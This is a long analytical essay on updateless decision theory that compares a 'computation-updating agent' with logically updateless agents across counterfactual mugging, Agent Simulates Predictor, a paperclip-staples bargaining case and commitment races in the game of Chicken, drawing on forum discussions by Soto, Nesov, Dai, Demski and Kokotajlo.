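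Yudkowsky, commenting on the same post, claimed much the same advantage for updatelessness. In his account, learning means reacting to news as one's past self would want, so an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant unless a perverse agent would punish it for having learned something, at a loss to the punisher. In the case of the digit, this favours the logically updateless agent, which can run the computer and still pay.

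Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn, but worried that it must decide in advance which discoveries may influence its actions, and that agents with different priors will decide differently. *Two Types of Updatelessness* describes the same difficulty in terms of time: nobody has found a clear line between thinking too little before choosing a policy and thinking too much. The computation-updating agent avoids this problem because it uses whatever it has computed by the time it acts. This is probably its main merit for the defender, who was "horrified by the mess" that comes from being updateless about logic.

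Another reader hoped to design a decision theory for which no information is hazardous. Soto thought this was equivalent to a theory that never performs better with access to commitments. He was fairly sure that only complete updatelessness qualifies, and he considers complete updatelessness bad for other reasons. If he is right, the computation-updating agent will sometimes want to bind itself. The defender conceded this, and said that an evidential agent in a world full of transparent Newcomb problems would also look for some outside means of commitment.

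However, an agent can refuse on Tuesday without breaking a plan. A commenter pointed to sophisticated choice, the standard philosophical account of planning over time, in which an agent predicts its own later choices and plans around them. On Monday, a sophisticated agent expects to refuse on Tuesday, so it never plans to pay. The reply was that, before the toss, such an agent would still turn itself into one that pays if it could. The objection to the computation-updating agent is therefore that it would replace its own rule, not that it fails to carry out its plans.

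### One digit learned in two ways

Soto first objected to the distinction between computing and observing. He cited *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, in which the philosopher W. V. O. Quine attacks the idea that truths divide neatly into analytic ones, which hold by virtue of meaning ("no bachelor is married"), and synthetic ones, which depend on how the world is. On Quine's view, we test our beliefs against experience together, as a web, and could in principle revise any of them in response. If there is no sharp boundary between the two kinds of truth, an agent that treats them differently seems to have no firm basis for doing so.

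Soto wasn't sure that the philosophical problem causes a practical one, and he set it aside by supposing that all the agents who matter would classify information the same way. The defender didn't see why they would need to agree. An agent's behaviour is well defined once its prior and observation channel are given, and agents that classify some edge cases differently can discuss them.

Another commenter offered a different criterion. Unlimited computing power would remove logical uncertainty, because the question has only one possible answer, but it would not remove empirical uncertainty, which is about several self-consistent worlds.

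This criterion classifies *facts*, whereas the defender's definition classifies the *routes* by which an agent learns them. The two differ when an agent uses a pocket calculator to find the parity of a digit of pi. The parity is a logical fact under the criterion however the agent learns it, but under the defender's definition it counts as observed, because the agent reads the result from a display.

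Suppose two computation-updating agents face the digit mugging, and the digit is even. The first computes the digit itself. Its calculations now include the answer, so it values paying at −$100 and refuses. The second reads "even" off a calculator that never makes mistakes. Its own calculations contain nothing about the digit, so it still values paying at $4,950 and pays. The agents act differently even though they have the same goals and are certain of the same fact.

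The defender is right that the definition does not depend on Quine's distinction, since it doesn't mention meaning or necessity. But it does depend on where the observation channel ends, which it doesn't specify. If the second agent solders the calculator's chip onto its own circuit board, the same signal from the same chip becomes an internal calculation, and the agent starts refusing. One could also count some internal reasoning as observation. A person who remembers the result of yesterday's long division is reading a record, much as one reads a display, and one forum participant held that people only ever *observe* their own reasoning.

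Because of where the boundary lies, the agent also cares how it does its arithmetic. On Monday it expects $4,950 from the game if it will read the digit off a calculator and nothing if it will do the sum itself. It would therefore pay a good deal to use the calculator. This gives it a reason to avoid thinking, which the defender wanted to prevent.

There is still some case for the boundary. A predictor can change a calculator's display without altering the agent's program, but it can't do the same for a sum in the agent's head. So an agent that pays when it read the result from a display, but refuses when it did the sum mentally, pays where the question "what would you have done?" has a definite answer. This seems a better defence of the boundary than any general claim about two kinds of truth, although it helps only if the agent and the predictor agree on what counts as an input.

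A related thought experiment concerns what knowledge from a calculator can be used for. You must answer on a test whether a complicated formula comes out even or odd. You use a calculator that is right 99% of the time, and it displays "even". A predictor then describes the counterfactual case in which the calculator displayed "odd", and lets you decide what is written on the answer sheet in that case.

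One natural thought is that the formula has the same value in both cases. You are 99% sure that it's even, so the calculator in the other case has probably made a mistake, and you should write "even" there too. The updateless calculation starts before you touched the calculator, with even odds on the formula:

| | Calculator displays "even" | Calculator displays "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Formula is even | 49.5% | 0.5% |
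| Formula is odd | 0.5% | 49.5% |

Among the cases where the display shows "odd", the formula is odd 99 times out of 100, so you should write "odd". The display you actually saw isn't one of those cases, so it doesn't help. The computation-updating agent agrees, because it learned the answer by observation and doesn't act on what it observes.

In one variant, you have worked out the answer by a method that fails once in a trillion times. In the other case, you would have only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten, and it would display the opposite answer. An updateless analysis that covers logic still favors using the old calculator's answer in that case. The computation-updating agent rejects that answer because it keeps its own result fixed and concludes that the old calculator has broken. Several readers objected that the right answer depends on how the other case comes about.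 If the predictor alters only the display, the formula is still even and "even" should be written on the sheet. If the machinery worked correctly and produced "odd" in the other case, then "odd" is the better answer.

Wherever the boundary lies, the agent's computation of its own choice needs special treatment. Suppose an agent that acts on everything it computes works out its own choice and becomes certain that it will refuse. Then "if I pay, something terrible happens" is true, but only because any conditional with a false first half counts as true. The agent could refuse because of that sentence, which would make its certainty correct. The definition therefore has to keep the agent's pending decision out of C, or use another way to compare options.

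Schwarz makes a related objection to functional decision theory, which evaluates an option by supposing that the agent's decision algorithm produces it. If the agent doesn't take that option, the supposition is mathematically false. He asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the *kind* of agent who chooses that option, which involves no impossibility, since such agents could exist.

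### A game in which refusing costs money whatever the digit

The strongest argument against acting on what one knows comes from the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. In this game, the predictor asks for money whether the parity is odd or even, and rewards an agent that would have paid had the parity been different. The payer ends up $9,900 richer than the refuser in the case that actually occurs, whereas in the mugging the payer's advantage is an average over two cases, one of which never happens.

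Two further policies explain the name:

| Policy | Digit even | Digit odd |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on either announcement | +$9,900 | +$9,900 |
| Refuse on either announcement | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only on "even" | −$100 | +$10,000 |
| Pay only on "odd" | +$10,000 | −$100 |

In the column for an even digit, the agent is $100 better off refusing when it hears "even", whatever it would do on hearing "odd". The same holds for an odd digit, with "even" and "odd" swapped. So the agent that hears "even" and the agent that hears "odd" are like two prisoners who each gain by defecting, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

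An agent that ranks policies by their average payoff under its prior can never end up in the refuser's position. If one policy beats another in every case, and the prior gives every case some weight, the first policy also has the higher average. A participant who came up with the game independently could not think of a reverse example, in which an agent that ignores its counterfactual selves is certain to get more.

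The game first appeared with a coin toss, and its proponent later extended it to a digit the agent cannot calculate. In both versions the agent learns the result from an announcement, which is an observation. The argument therefore counts against the fully updating agent but not against the computation-updating agent, which pays in both versions and collects its $9,900.

If the computation-updating agent can calculate the digit and the predictor still relies on announcements, the agent can again pay only when the announcement is false. It then earns $10,000 at no cost, $100 more than the payer gets.

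The argument applies to the computation-updating agent only if the predictor also falsifies the calculation. The altered copy then believes the digit is odd, hears "odd" and decides what to do. If the copy refuses for the same reason the original would refuse on "even", the agent gets nothing whether the digit is odd or even.

Even then, the agent can pay without giving up anything it has computed. A critic reasoned that the original and the altered copy run the same procedure and differ only in a detail that doesn't affect the choice, like twins who face the same dilemma in a green room and a blue one. The original can therefore expect the copy to choose as the original does. Paying brings the original $10,000 in the real world through the prediction, so it has a reason to pay even if it doesn't care about an agent in an impossible situation.

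The argument's proponent had wanted to refute the principle that any fact the agent knows before deciding must hold in every case it considers. Anyone who refuses to pay in the mugging because "the digit is in fact even" seems to rely on this principle. The critic answered that the principle conflates facts that depend on the agent's decision with facts that don't. The proponent granted that the principle leads to refusal in the two-sided game only if one also assumes that the agent's response to "even" is independent of its response to "odd".

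The proponent then suggested breaking the symmetry by asking for $200 in one case and $100 in the other. The agent then can't simply infer that it will do the same in both, so it may have to choose a whole strategy. This weakens the link between its two choices but doesn't remove it. The prize is at least fifty times the price in either case, so a procedure that pays $100 for this reason will very likely pay $200 too.

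None of this gives the agent a reason to pay in the one-sided game. When the digit is even, the predictor asks for $100 and pays no reward, so the agent gains nothing in the real world by influencing what its copy does. Neither paying nor refusing is the better policy in both cases, so the choice depends on the prior, and the computation-updating agent no longer accepts a prior of one half.

The proponent conceded that someone can pay in the two-sided game and refuse in the mugging, but thought the two-sided game still defeats the best objection to paying in the mugging. A commenter doubted even this, because a person who pays only in the two-sided game will say that paying is better in the situation they are in, and has been given no reason to consider any other. *Two Types of Updatelessness* supports separating the two cases, since it mentions asymptotic decision theory as a proposal that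 gets the all-upside cases right without paying in the mugging.

The same post's example of an all-upside case hurts the computation-updating agent more. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent faces Newcomb's problem with the large box closed, and the predictor has much less computing power than the agent. The agent can learn the forecast by running the predictor's program. If the predictor forecast that the agent would take only the large box, that box contains $1,000,000, and taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it forecast that the agent would take both, the large box is empty, and taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing.

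An agent that acts on this calculation takes both boxes either way. Even a slow predictor can work that out from the agent's decision rule, so the predictor leaves the large box empty and the agent gets $1,000. An agent that does the same calculation but sticks to a policy of taking one box gets the million if the predictor can recognize the policy. Here the predictor doesn't have to alter any arithmetic, and the better policy doesn't depend on anyone's prior about a digit.

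The reasoning about twins doesn't help the computation-updating agent this time. In the two-sided game, it didn't know what the predictor had concluded about its copy, so it could treat its own choice as evidence of that conclusion. Here it has computed the forecast and holds it fixed. It can still get the million if it decides without running the predictor's program or otherwise learning the forecast, but then it has a reason to avoid thinking.

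## Why the situation may be rare

The defender of the computation-updating agent never argues that logical counterfactual muggings are rare, and only says it is hard to see why they would be common. Soto disagrees with the defender about much else, but in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* he too calls counterfactual mugging "a very weird game that we'll almost certainly never experience", though he thinks bargaining supplies common equivalents. An argument for rarity has to start from what the game requires. Four things must hold together:

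1. Someone predicts the agent better than chance.
2. That party's reward depends on what the agent would do if a mathematical fact were different.
3. The agent doesn't know the fact when it settles its policy, but has calculated it by the time it must pay.
4. Nobody picked the fact in order to take the agent's money.

### Someone who can predict the agent

The predictor doesn't have to be very good. Suppose it forecasts correctly, with probability p, whether the agent would pay, and the digit is equally likely to be odd or even. A payer expects ½ × p × $10,000 − ½ × $100. A refuser, whom the predictor sometimes mistakes for a payer, expects ½ × (1 − p) × $10,000. Paying is the better policy if

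2p − 1 > 100 / 10,000

which means that p must be above 50.5%. Soto remarks that any better-than-chance prediction is enough, which is nearly right. His own version offers $1,000 against $100, and there p must be above 55%. Lenders and employers probably predict people that well every day.

A commenter on Soto's post pointed out that an agent can make itself hard to predict. It could base its choice on some scrambled detail of its own past that it can compute easily but anyone simulating it can't. But the commenter's own figures suggest that most agents that want the reward would do better to be easy to predict. In Soto's version, an agent that posts a bond guaranteeing payment expects $450, and one with a perfect way of cheating expects $500. An agent that is merely unpredictable expects only $250 if the predictor guesses at random, even if the agent never pays.

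The idea of such a predictor also faces a philosophical objection. In a blog post from October 2025, thiagovscoelho argues that Newcomb's problem never happens, quoting the philosopher J. L. Mackie's view that it is "of a kind that simply cannot occur". On this argument, to be in the problem you must know, without relying on any knowledge of what you will do, that the prediction will match your act. You can't know this if your deliberation can still change the act, and if some mechanism bypasses your deliberation and ties the prediction to the act, you have nothing left to decide.

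The second half of this dilemma is doubtful. A predictor that runs a copy of the agent's program predicts correctly because the copy deliberates as the agent does. The agent can know this before it decides, and its deliberation still determines what it does.

The same post reports José Luis Bermúdez's case against several supposed real-life examples. In one of them, a hidden predisposition causes both lung disease and a liking for cigarettes, so smoking looks like evidence of disease without causing it. Bermúdez answers that someone who already knows they like the idea of smoking learns nothing more about the predisposition by smoking. This argument works against examples that rely on a correlation rather than a predictor, but it doesn't apply to a driver who predicts what a stranded hitchhiker will do.

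These objections don't help the defender much. If nobody ever faces a predictor, logical counterfactual muggings never happen, but neither do the Newcomb-like problems that gave the defender a reason to be updateless about observations.

### Someone who would offer the game

The desert driver predicts whether the hitchhiker will pay because the driver wants the fare, but it is much harder to say why anyone would offer a mugging. The predictor loses every dollar the agent gains, so a predictor that plays honestly against a payer loses $4,950 on average. Few real parties behave like Omega, which, as Nesov wrote in reply to a reader of *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, "is not trying to win, it just implements the thought experiment".

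The nearest everyday case is an unenforced bet on a calculation. Two people bet on the parity of a digit that neither has worked out, and each bets only with people they expect to pay up. Later they both calculate the digit. The loser gains nothing by paying, but the winner would have declined the bet if they had expected the loser to refuse. Neither has to imagine different arithmetic, because each predicts whether the other will pay before knowing the digit.

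Bets like this do happen, but they differ from the mugging in several ways. The loser usually has other reasons to pay, such as protecting a reputation or being offered another bet. Nobody with ordinary motives offers odds of a hundred to one on an even chance, and at fair odds the bet is worth nothing on average to someone who values every dollar equally. Both sides can gain only if they value the outcomes differently, as an insurer and its customer do. The loser also agreed to the bet, and so had a chance to commit to paying beforehand. A mugging without notice requires a party that predicts, without being asked, what the agent would do and makes a generous payment conditional on that prediction.

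### A fact that the agent works out in between

Facts that an agent doesn't know at first and calculates later are common. Soto observes that the choice between learning a fact and staying updateless about it arises for the trillionth, hundredth, and tenth digits of pi, and for Fermat's Last Theorem. An agent knows some of these facts before it settles on any policy, and in those cases its earlier and later selves both refuse to pay.

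The agent must also have some reason to think that it can't determine the fact. A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* gave an example in which the agent searches short proofs and the predictor can use medium ones, which are enough to simulate the agent completely. Settling whether a certain digit is even or odd takes a long proof. For each action, the agent looks for a short proof of what it would get if the digit were even and if it were odd, and adds the two amounts. It then takes the action with the highest total.

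- The agent easily proves that paying yields −$100 in one case and $10,000 in the other, for a total of $9,900.
- To prefer refusing, it would have to prove that a refuser gets the reward as well. The predictor gives the reward only if it finds a medium proof that "if the digit is even, the agent pays".
- If the agent refuses, there is also a medium proof that it refuses. Together, the two proofs would show that the digit is not even, and would do so without a long proof. By assumption that is impossible, so the agent pays.

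The commenter wasn't satisfied with this, because only an outsider knows that the digit needs a long proof. As far as the agent can tell, a medium-length proof might show that the digit is odd. Such a proof would imply "if the digit is even, the agent pays" for every agent, so agents that refuse would get the reward too. An agent too weak to calculate the digit is also too weak to prove that calculating it is hard, so it pays only because it can't work out what would happen if it refused.

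The reply was that an agent can guess that a problem is hard, from experience or from cryptographers' assumptions, and the commenter conceded that this might work. The factors of a very large number are therefore a good candidate for the game. The agent has a weaker reason to commit to paying if the fact might turn out to be easy to work out.

The agent then has to do the sum itself, because a computation-updating agent that only reads the answer off a screen will pay. People get the results of nearly all long calculations from a screen, so the problem should arise less often for them than for a program that does its own arithmetic.

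### A fact nobody picked to win with

A predictor can't control how a fair coin lands, but it can look up digits of pi in advance and choose a position that suits it. In the discussion under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a reader argued that the predictor's inner workings therefore can't be ignored when the game uses a digit.

Suppose that some predictors are honest and others are frauds that only bring up even digits. An honest game is worth $4,950 to a payer on average, and a fraudulent one costs $100, so the payer comes out ahead as long as it meets fewer than 49.5 frauds for each honest predictor. Frauds could exceed that ratio, because an honest predictor loses thousands of dollars per game on average, while a fraud makes $100 each time and needs to know only one even digit. Frauds also have an incentive to seek out known payers. If the ratio is exceeded and the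 agent can't tell frauds from honest predictors, even its earlier self would want it to refuse.

The agent could demand a guarantee. In a footnote, Soto suggests that the predictor ask for a random number before the agent knows the game, then use it as the digit's position. The reader in the 2012 discussion suggested that the predictor toss a coin to decide whether to check for oddness or evenness.

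Another participant replied with a stranger case, in which the predictor rewards the agent if the 10^10th digit is 0, 2 or 5. The predictor picked those numbers because people have ten fingers, and used a rule about letters of the alphabet to choose a reward over a punishment. The reader answered that an agent that can verify the numbers were chosen only for that reason should treat the event as having a probability of 0.3. If the agent can check the randomness, nobody can exploit it for money, and in that case the reader was willing to keep paying even when the digit had become as obvious as 2 + 2 = 4.

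Commenters on *Two Types of Updatelessness* reached a similar view using a more extreme example. A predictor says it would have given you $100 if the second prime number were 4, and asks for $1 because it isn't. One commenter thought the agent should model how the predictor chose that fact. If the predictor searches for complicated false statements, the agent should never pay, even when it can't yet tell that a statement is false. The reply was that if a fair process is equally likely to pick true statements, the agent might pay even when the statement is "P and not P", as part of a policy that does well on average.

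### When a random draw turns the digit into a coin

These guarantees also help the defender because they bring an ordinary chance event into the game. A computation-updating agent ignores what it observes about chance events when it ranks policies.

In Nesov's example with two positions, the predictor draws 10,000 or 10,001 at random and announces the position. The agent has already calculated that the digits there are 8 and 5, respectively. If the draw is 10,000, the digit is even and the predictor asks for $100. If the draw is 10,001, the predictor runs the agent on the input "10,000" and gives the reward if it pays. The agent's prior still gives each draw a probability of one half, so paying has an expected value of $4,950, as it does with a coin. The agent therefore pays on hearing "10,000", although it knows the digit is even. The predictor changes only the agent's input, so it doesn't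 have to falsify any arithmetic.

The draw doesn't have to be fair for the agent to pay. Let w be the probability that the agent, before hearing the position, would have given to an odd digit, the outcome that favours it. The expected value of paying is w × $10,000 − (1 − w) × $100, so the agent pays whenever w is above 1/101, or just under 1%. This also covers the reader's proposal to toss a coin between "odd" and "even", provided that the predictor considers what the agent would do if the coin landed the other way.

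This can fail in two ways. First, the predictor might draw position 10,001 and then ask what the agent would do if the digit there were even. The agent's answer at 10,000 then affects the reward only if a single rule covers both positions, so an agent that decides each position separately will refuse at 10,000. Second, the randomness might come from the agent's own computation. If Soto's predictor asks for a number and the agent rolls a die, the number is an observation, but if the agent generates it by a fixed calculation in its own head, the number is something the agent has computed, and the agent refuses.

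These arguments rule out much of what the list allowed. A fact causes trouble only if it is practically the same in every universe the agent thought possible and nobody picked it to cheat the agent. But when a predictor proves its honesty by drawing lots, it usually turns the game into one where the computation-updating agent pays.

The remaining cases could arise if nobody picks the fact. In the 2012 discussion, someone proposed a world with a built-in predictor that always uses the millionth digit. The reader who had raised the question of motives asked where such a world would come from. If another predictor made it, the same suspicion applies to that predictor. If it follows from the laws of physics, the mugging is a poor model of those laws, since they never produce bargains that depend on 2 + 2 being 5. The reply was that the bargains might depend on more complicated facts, which a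 later version of the agent will find just as trivial. That is possible, but nobody in the exchange gave an example.

### What refusing costs

Let f be the number of games that meet all four conditions, that involve no saving random draw, and that the agent did not see coming. (An agent that sees a game coming may be able to bind itself, which lowers f.) The count includes games in which the digit turns out to favour the agent. By the estimate it would have made beforehand, an agent that refuses forgoes

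f × $4,950

Only someone who gives weight to the earlier estimate will call this a cost.

The gain from being logically updateless has to be weighed against K, the value of the computations that such an agent would have to leave unused. By the earlier estimate, it is better to be the computation-updating agent if K is greater than f × $4,950. If f is 2, for example, K would have to exceed $9,900.

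K is only part of the value of the agent's later thinking, since a logically updateless agent can still use a digit where its early policy tells it to. In another footnote, Soto describes a case where K would be zero. If you knew that a digit's only use would be to answer a question on a television quiz, you could commit to calculating it there, using it and forgetting it. You could also commit to paying in this exact mugging and use the digit freely everywhere else, if you knew that the mugging was the only danger. K comes from not knowing in advance which situations will arise.

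The gain from being updateless is also less certain than the formula suggests. In *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50% chance of ending up in "Lizard World", whose inhabitants greatly reward anyone whose policy is to update. An updateless agent with this prior refuses muggings on Earth if the lizards' reward is worth more than the muggings. It never collects the f × $4,950, and it keeps refusing even after it learns that the lizards don't exist. Priors broad enough to learn from contain many such possibilities, so a logically updateless agent won't necessarily do well in the mugging.

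Demski also describes a predictor that returns every week, forever, and always uses the same digit. After a hundred weeks, a payer has either won $1,000,000 or lost $10,000. The formula values the policy at $495,000 beforehand, the same as it would for a hundred separate digits. Demski expects many readers who would pay once to feel foolish by the hundredth week. He considers a compromise in which an agent eventually updates on each fact but stays updateless about recent ones. Such an agent could still learn to pay in muggings over new coins, but would stop paying when the predictor reuses the old digit.

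Nobody has measured f or K. Without them, the argument from rarity gives a reason to expect few literal muggings, but it cannot show that the computation-updating agent does better overall. Even a very small f would not be enough to show this, because the $4,950 is only the stake Nesov chose, and one game with a prize a million times larger counts as much as a million ordinary ones.

Some work on updateless agents assumes a kind of rarity. Soto mentions unpublished results by a researcher called Diffractor, in which updateless policies eventually achieve good payoffs, assuming there isn't too much information an agent would be better off not learning. Demski suggests a similar assumption, that there is a limit to how much what happens in one possible case can depend on what the agent does in another. An imaginary critic in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* objects that unless reality has such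 a limit, advising people to make this assumption is advising them to be delusional. Demski concedes, at least for the moment, that reality doesn't rule out endless muggings or Lizard Worlds. He compares the limit to the assumption, common in learning theory, that an environment contains no deadly traps. Nobody believes that about the real world, but an agent that took every possible trap seriously would never explore, and so would never learn.

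## Whether bargaining has the same structure

Soto has made a stronger and a weaker claim about how often bargaining produces situations equivalent to the mugging. In his post, he says they are "the norm" when agents act strategically towards each other. In a later comment to the defender of the computation-updating agent, he says only that they might be common, because some priors would lead agents to commit too early. If the stronger claim is right, a count of literal muggings badly understates how often the computation-updating agent loses out.

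### Paperclips and staples

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) described a bargaining problem of this kind long before Soto's post. In it, you are an agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist. Omega tells you that it calculated the millionth digit of pi and found it odd, so it made a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples and put you in control. If the digit had been even, the universe could have produced either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples, and Omega would have given control to an agent that cares only about staples. You check the calculation and get the same answer.

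The staples maximizer then asks you for control. It argues that before you knew the digit, you would both have agreed that whoever got control would hand it to the other. In paperclips, the agreement is worth this much:

| | Digit odd, you have control | Digit even, staples maximizer has control | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whoever has control keeps it | 10¹⁰ | 0 | 5 × 10⁹ |
| Whoever has control hands it over | 0 | 10²⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁹ |

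The figures for staples are symmetric, so by the earlier estimate the swap is worth ten billion times as much to each agent as keeping control. But once you know the digit is odd, you would lose 10¹⁰ paperclips by handing over control and gain none.

In the mugging, the predictor plays at a loss for no clear reason. In the bargaining case, the agent making the request wants something, and both agents would have welcomed the deal beforehand. The set-up is still contrived, because Omega has to give each agent the universe that suits the other better. You also need some assurance that the staples maximizer would have handed over control if the digit had been even. One reader thought that if the two agents really used the same decision rule, the staples maximizer wouldn't need to ask.

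Dai didn't say who was right, but he asked two questions. If you should honour the deal you would have made without knowing the millionth digit, should you also honour the one you would have made without knowing the first digit, or without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2? And if you should refuse, does it follow that you shouldn't have agreed to the swap even before you knew the digit?

His more realistic example has two people negotiating over the goals of an AI system they are building together. They could fix the weight of each person's goals now, but they don't yet know how powerful the system will be or how efficiently it could serve either of them. Or they could let the system set the weights later, using an agreed bargaining formula and whatever it has worked out by then. If the staples maximizer is right, they might even have to bargain as though they knew less than they do.

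Nesov's first answer was to keep control. Two agents who coordinate can use any knowledge they share, and both of these agents can calculate the digit. Their shared knowledge rules out the universe in which the staples maximizer has control, so the staples maximizer has nothing to trade. With a coin toss, shared knowledge wouldn't rule out either universe. Nesov also called the agent with control the winner and the other agent the loser. Only the winner can hand over the 10²⁰, which only the loser wants. A winner who doesn't know its own position might cooperate in case it is the loser, but a winner who knows has no reason to. On this view, calculating the digit makes the winner stronger and the loser weaker.

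Dai then asked what you would do if Omega explained the set-up before you could calculate the digit and let you change your decision theory. You would apparently choose one that later gives up control. Nesov changed his mind more than once and ended up unsure how to decide. It bothered him that learning the digit lowers your expected payoff whatever the digit turns out to be. Dai replied that he was in a similar state.

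Another participant argued that such digits would come out each way about half the time, so an agent that always cooperates does well over many games. Nesov objected that this agent is cooperating with players in other games, which the thought experiment was supposed to exclude. They agreed that cooperating is right only to the extent that you can't isolate this game from others like it.

A later commenter based an argument on those other games. If there are a vast number of universes, the roles are presumably reversed in about half of the universes where such a game takes place. A paperclip maximizer can then give up control here because staples maximizers that reason in the same way will give up control elsewhere. The argument doesn't require logical uncertainty. Omega could land on a planet, find two agents with unrelated goals, and offer one of them a choice between 10¹⁰ units of what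 it wants and 10²⁰ units of what the other wants.

The commenter also noticed two limits. Suppose one agent wants as many paperclips *minus staples* as possible, and the other wants the reverse. If both give up control, the first agent loses 10²⁰ in one universe and gains 10²⁰ in another. If both keep control, it gains 10¹⁰ in one and loses 10¹⁰ in the other. Its total is zero either way, so it gains nothing by trading. The argument also assumes that the two goals are interchangeable, which they aren't if one agent wants slips of paper stating that the millionth digit of pi is odd.

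This helps the defender, because a computation-updating agent learns its role by observation, and knowing the digit doesn't change its estimate of how many universes have the roles reversed. If its prior gives those universes enough weight, it hands over control, just as it pays in the coin game. It keeps control only if nothing like this game happens anywhere else, or if its goals are too opposed to the other agent's for the two to trade.

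### Why thinking can lose a game of Chicken

Soto's own example is the game of Chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can yield by swerving or hold out by driving straight on. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with yours first:

| | The other driver yields | The other driver holds out |
|---|---|---|
| You yield | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| You hold out | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

If you know what the other driver will do, your best response is to do the opposite. But if the other driver knows you respond this way, they can exploit you by throwing their steering wheel out of the window. You then swerve and get 1 instead of 2. So each driver has a reason to throw out the wheel first. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this as a race in which agents want to commit as soon as possible, sometimes with disastrous results.

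Suppose you expect to get 1 if you wait, because the other driver will take advantage of it. If you commit to holding out without learning anything more, you get 3 if the other driver yields and −10 if not. Let q be your probability that the other driver yields. Committing is better if

3q − 10(1 − q) > 1

which means that q must be above 11/13, or about 85%. If both drivers put q at 0.9, each of them values committing at 1.7, which is more than 1. They both commit, and both get −10.

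The result depends heavily on what a driver expects from waiting. Suppose a driver who waits gets 2 if the other driver is also willing to yield, and 1 otherwise. Waiting is then worth 1 + q, the threshold rises to 11/12, and drivers who put q at 0.9 don't commit. If the other driver's choice doesn't depend on theirs, a driver can find out what it is and do the opposite. This is worth 1 + 2q, which is never less than the value of committing blind. Soto makes the same point when he says that no race occurs if each agent believes the other's action is independent of its own.

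This can happen without the drivers watching each other. For Kokotajlo, "first" depends on which of the other agent's commitments an agent has learned about when it makes its own choice, not on clock time. Soto adds that an agent can learn about these commitments just by thinking. Guessing what an opponent will do is a rough simulation of the opponent, and even a little reasoning about its incentives can reveal that it will hold out. An agent that works this out and responds to it will yield, though it might have won if it had committed before thinking about the opponent.

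Thinking further doesn't obviously solve the problem. A commenter under Soto's post considered an opponent that yields to anyone who always holds out. Against that opponent, you should become an agent that always holds out. But if opponents can predict that you would yield to such an agent, they will become one themselves, so you should refuse to yield. That makes you an agent that always holds out too, and two such agents crash when they meet.

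Another reader doubted that updateless agents could race at all, because each agent's program already determines its decision and calculating the decision only reveals it. Soto accepted that there is a fact about what each program outputs, but neither agent knows that fact while it is still reasoning, so both are logically uncertain about their own choices and each other's. An agent can therefore believe that if it stops thinking early and holds out, the other is more likely to yield. Kokotajlo likewise says that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, and that an agent which isn't logically omniscient must decide how long to think before making them.

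Even agents that only want to protect themselves can end up in a fight. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but define bullying differently. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution gives as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

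For example, suppose A and B are dividing 10 units of something, but A has no use for more than 5. The Nash solution gives 5 to each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives 3⅓ to A and 6⅔ to B, so each gets two thirds of its maximum. If A insists on the first solution and B on the second, they demand 11⅔ units between them. Each thinks its own demand is fair and the other is bullying it.

### How closely Chicken matches the mugging

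The two games correspond as follows:

| Digit mugging | Chicken |
|---|---|
| Whether the digit is even | Whether the opponent will hold out |
| Calculating the digit | Working out what the opponent will do |
| Paying $100 when the digit is even | Holding out against an opponent that also holds out |
| Getting $10,000 when the digit is odd, because one would have paid | Getting 3 because the opponent foresaw that one would hold out, and yielded |
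| Refusing after calculating that the digit is even | Yielding after working out that the opponent will hold out |

In both games, an agent can improve its prospects by accepting a loss in one case so that another party treats it better in the other. It loses this benefit if it learns which case it is in and acts on that knowledge. Soto is right that this conflict between learning and leverage also occurs in bargaining.

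But the stakes are very different. By the earlier estimate, a firm policy that gains G in the favourable case and loses L in the unfavourable one is worth adopting if the favourable case has a probability above L / (L + G). In the mugging, this threshold is just under 1%. In Chicken, compared with waiting and getting 1, L is 11 and G is 2, so the threshold is about 85%. Paying in the mugging is therefore worthwhile under almost any prior, but committing blind in Chicken requires a very optimistic one.

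The two problems also differ in where their probabilities come from. An agent that can't calculate a distant digit of pi has good reason to give even odds, and nothing it does will change the digit. Chicken has no such neutral coin, because whether the opponent yields depends on what it believes about the agent, and the opponent may be choosing its own commitment in order to win. When both drivers put q at 0.9, each is 90% confident that the other will yield, although the other has the same beliefs and is therefore certain to commit. They would have realized this if they had reasoned a little further instead of choosing to stop.

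If every agent paid in the mugging, only the predictor would lose money. In Chicken, a successful commitment only moves a point from one driver to the other, since the payoffs add up to 4 whether one driver yields or both do. If both hold out, the total falls to −20. So a rule that helps an agent who is alone in following it can be disastrous when everyone follows it. Soto himself thinks it would be bad if very capable agents made strong updateless commitments.

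Agents might escape this problem by being updateless from an even earlier point, before they know who they are. An agent with an equal chance of being either driver gets an average of 2 if at most one driver holds out and −10 if both do, so it would never want both to commit. However, the agents would have to settle on the same starting point without coordinating first. One critic also thought some aggressive commitments would survive. If winning were worth 30 to a powerful driver instead of 3, an agent that might turn out to be either driver would prefer a policy under which the powerful one holds out and the weak one yields.

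The incentive to commit also depends on how the other agents respond. With the payoffs above, committing blind stops being worthwhile once about 15% of opponents hold out regardless. One participant in the discussion of commitment races observed that threats are worthwhile against agents that respond only to expected consequences, but not against agents with good defences against exploitation. An aggressive agent facing well-defended opponents wastes resources, gets into fights, and may provoke others into joining forces against it.

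It is only partly true that commitment races "bottom out in a reasonable way" if agents act on what they compute, as the defender of the computation-updating agent claimed. An agent that works out that its opponent is committed will yield and get 1 instead of −10. But because it expects to yield, it would sometimes do better not to work this out, or to commit before working it out. It loses less by yielding than it would in a crash, but opponents could exploit it repeatedly. Soto compares agents that stake everything on their prior to gamblers who maximize expected wealth and go broke, while more cautious bettors survive. He leaves open whether this survival advantage outweighs the resources that updating agents lose to exploitation.

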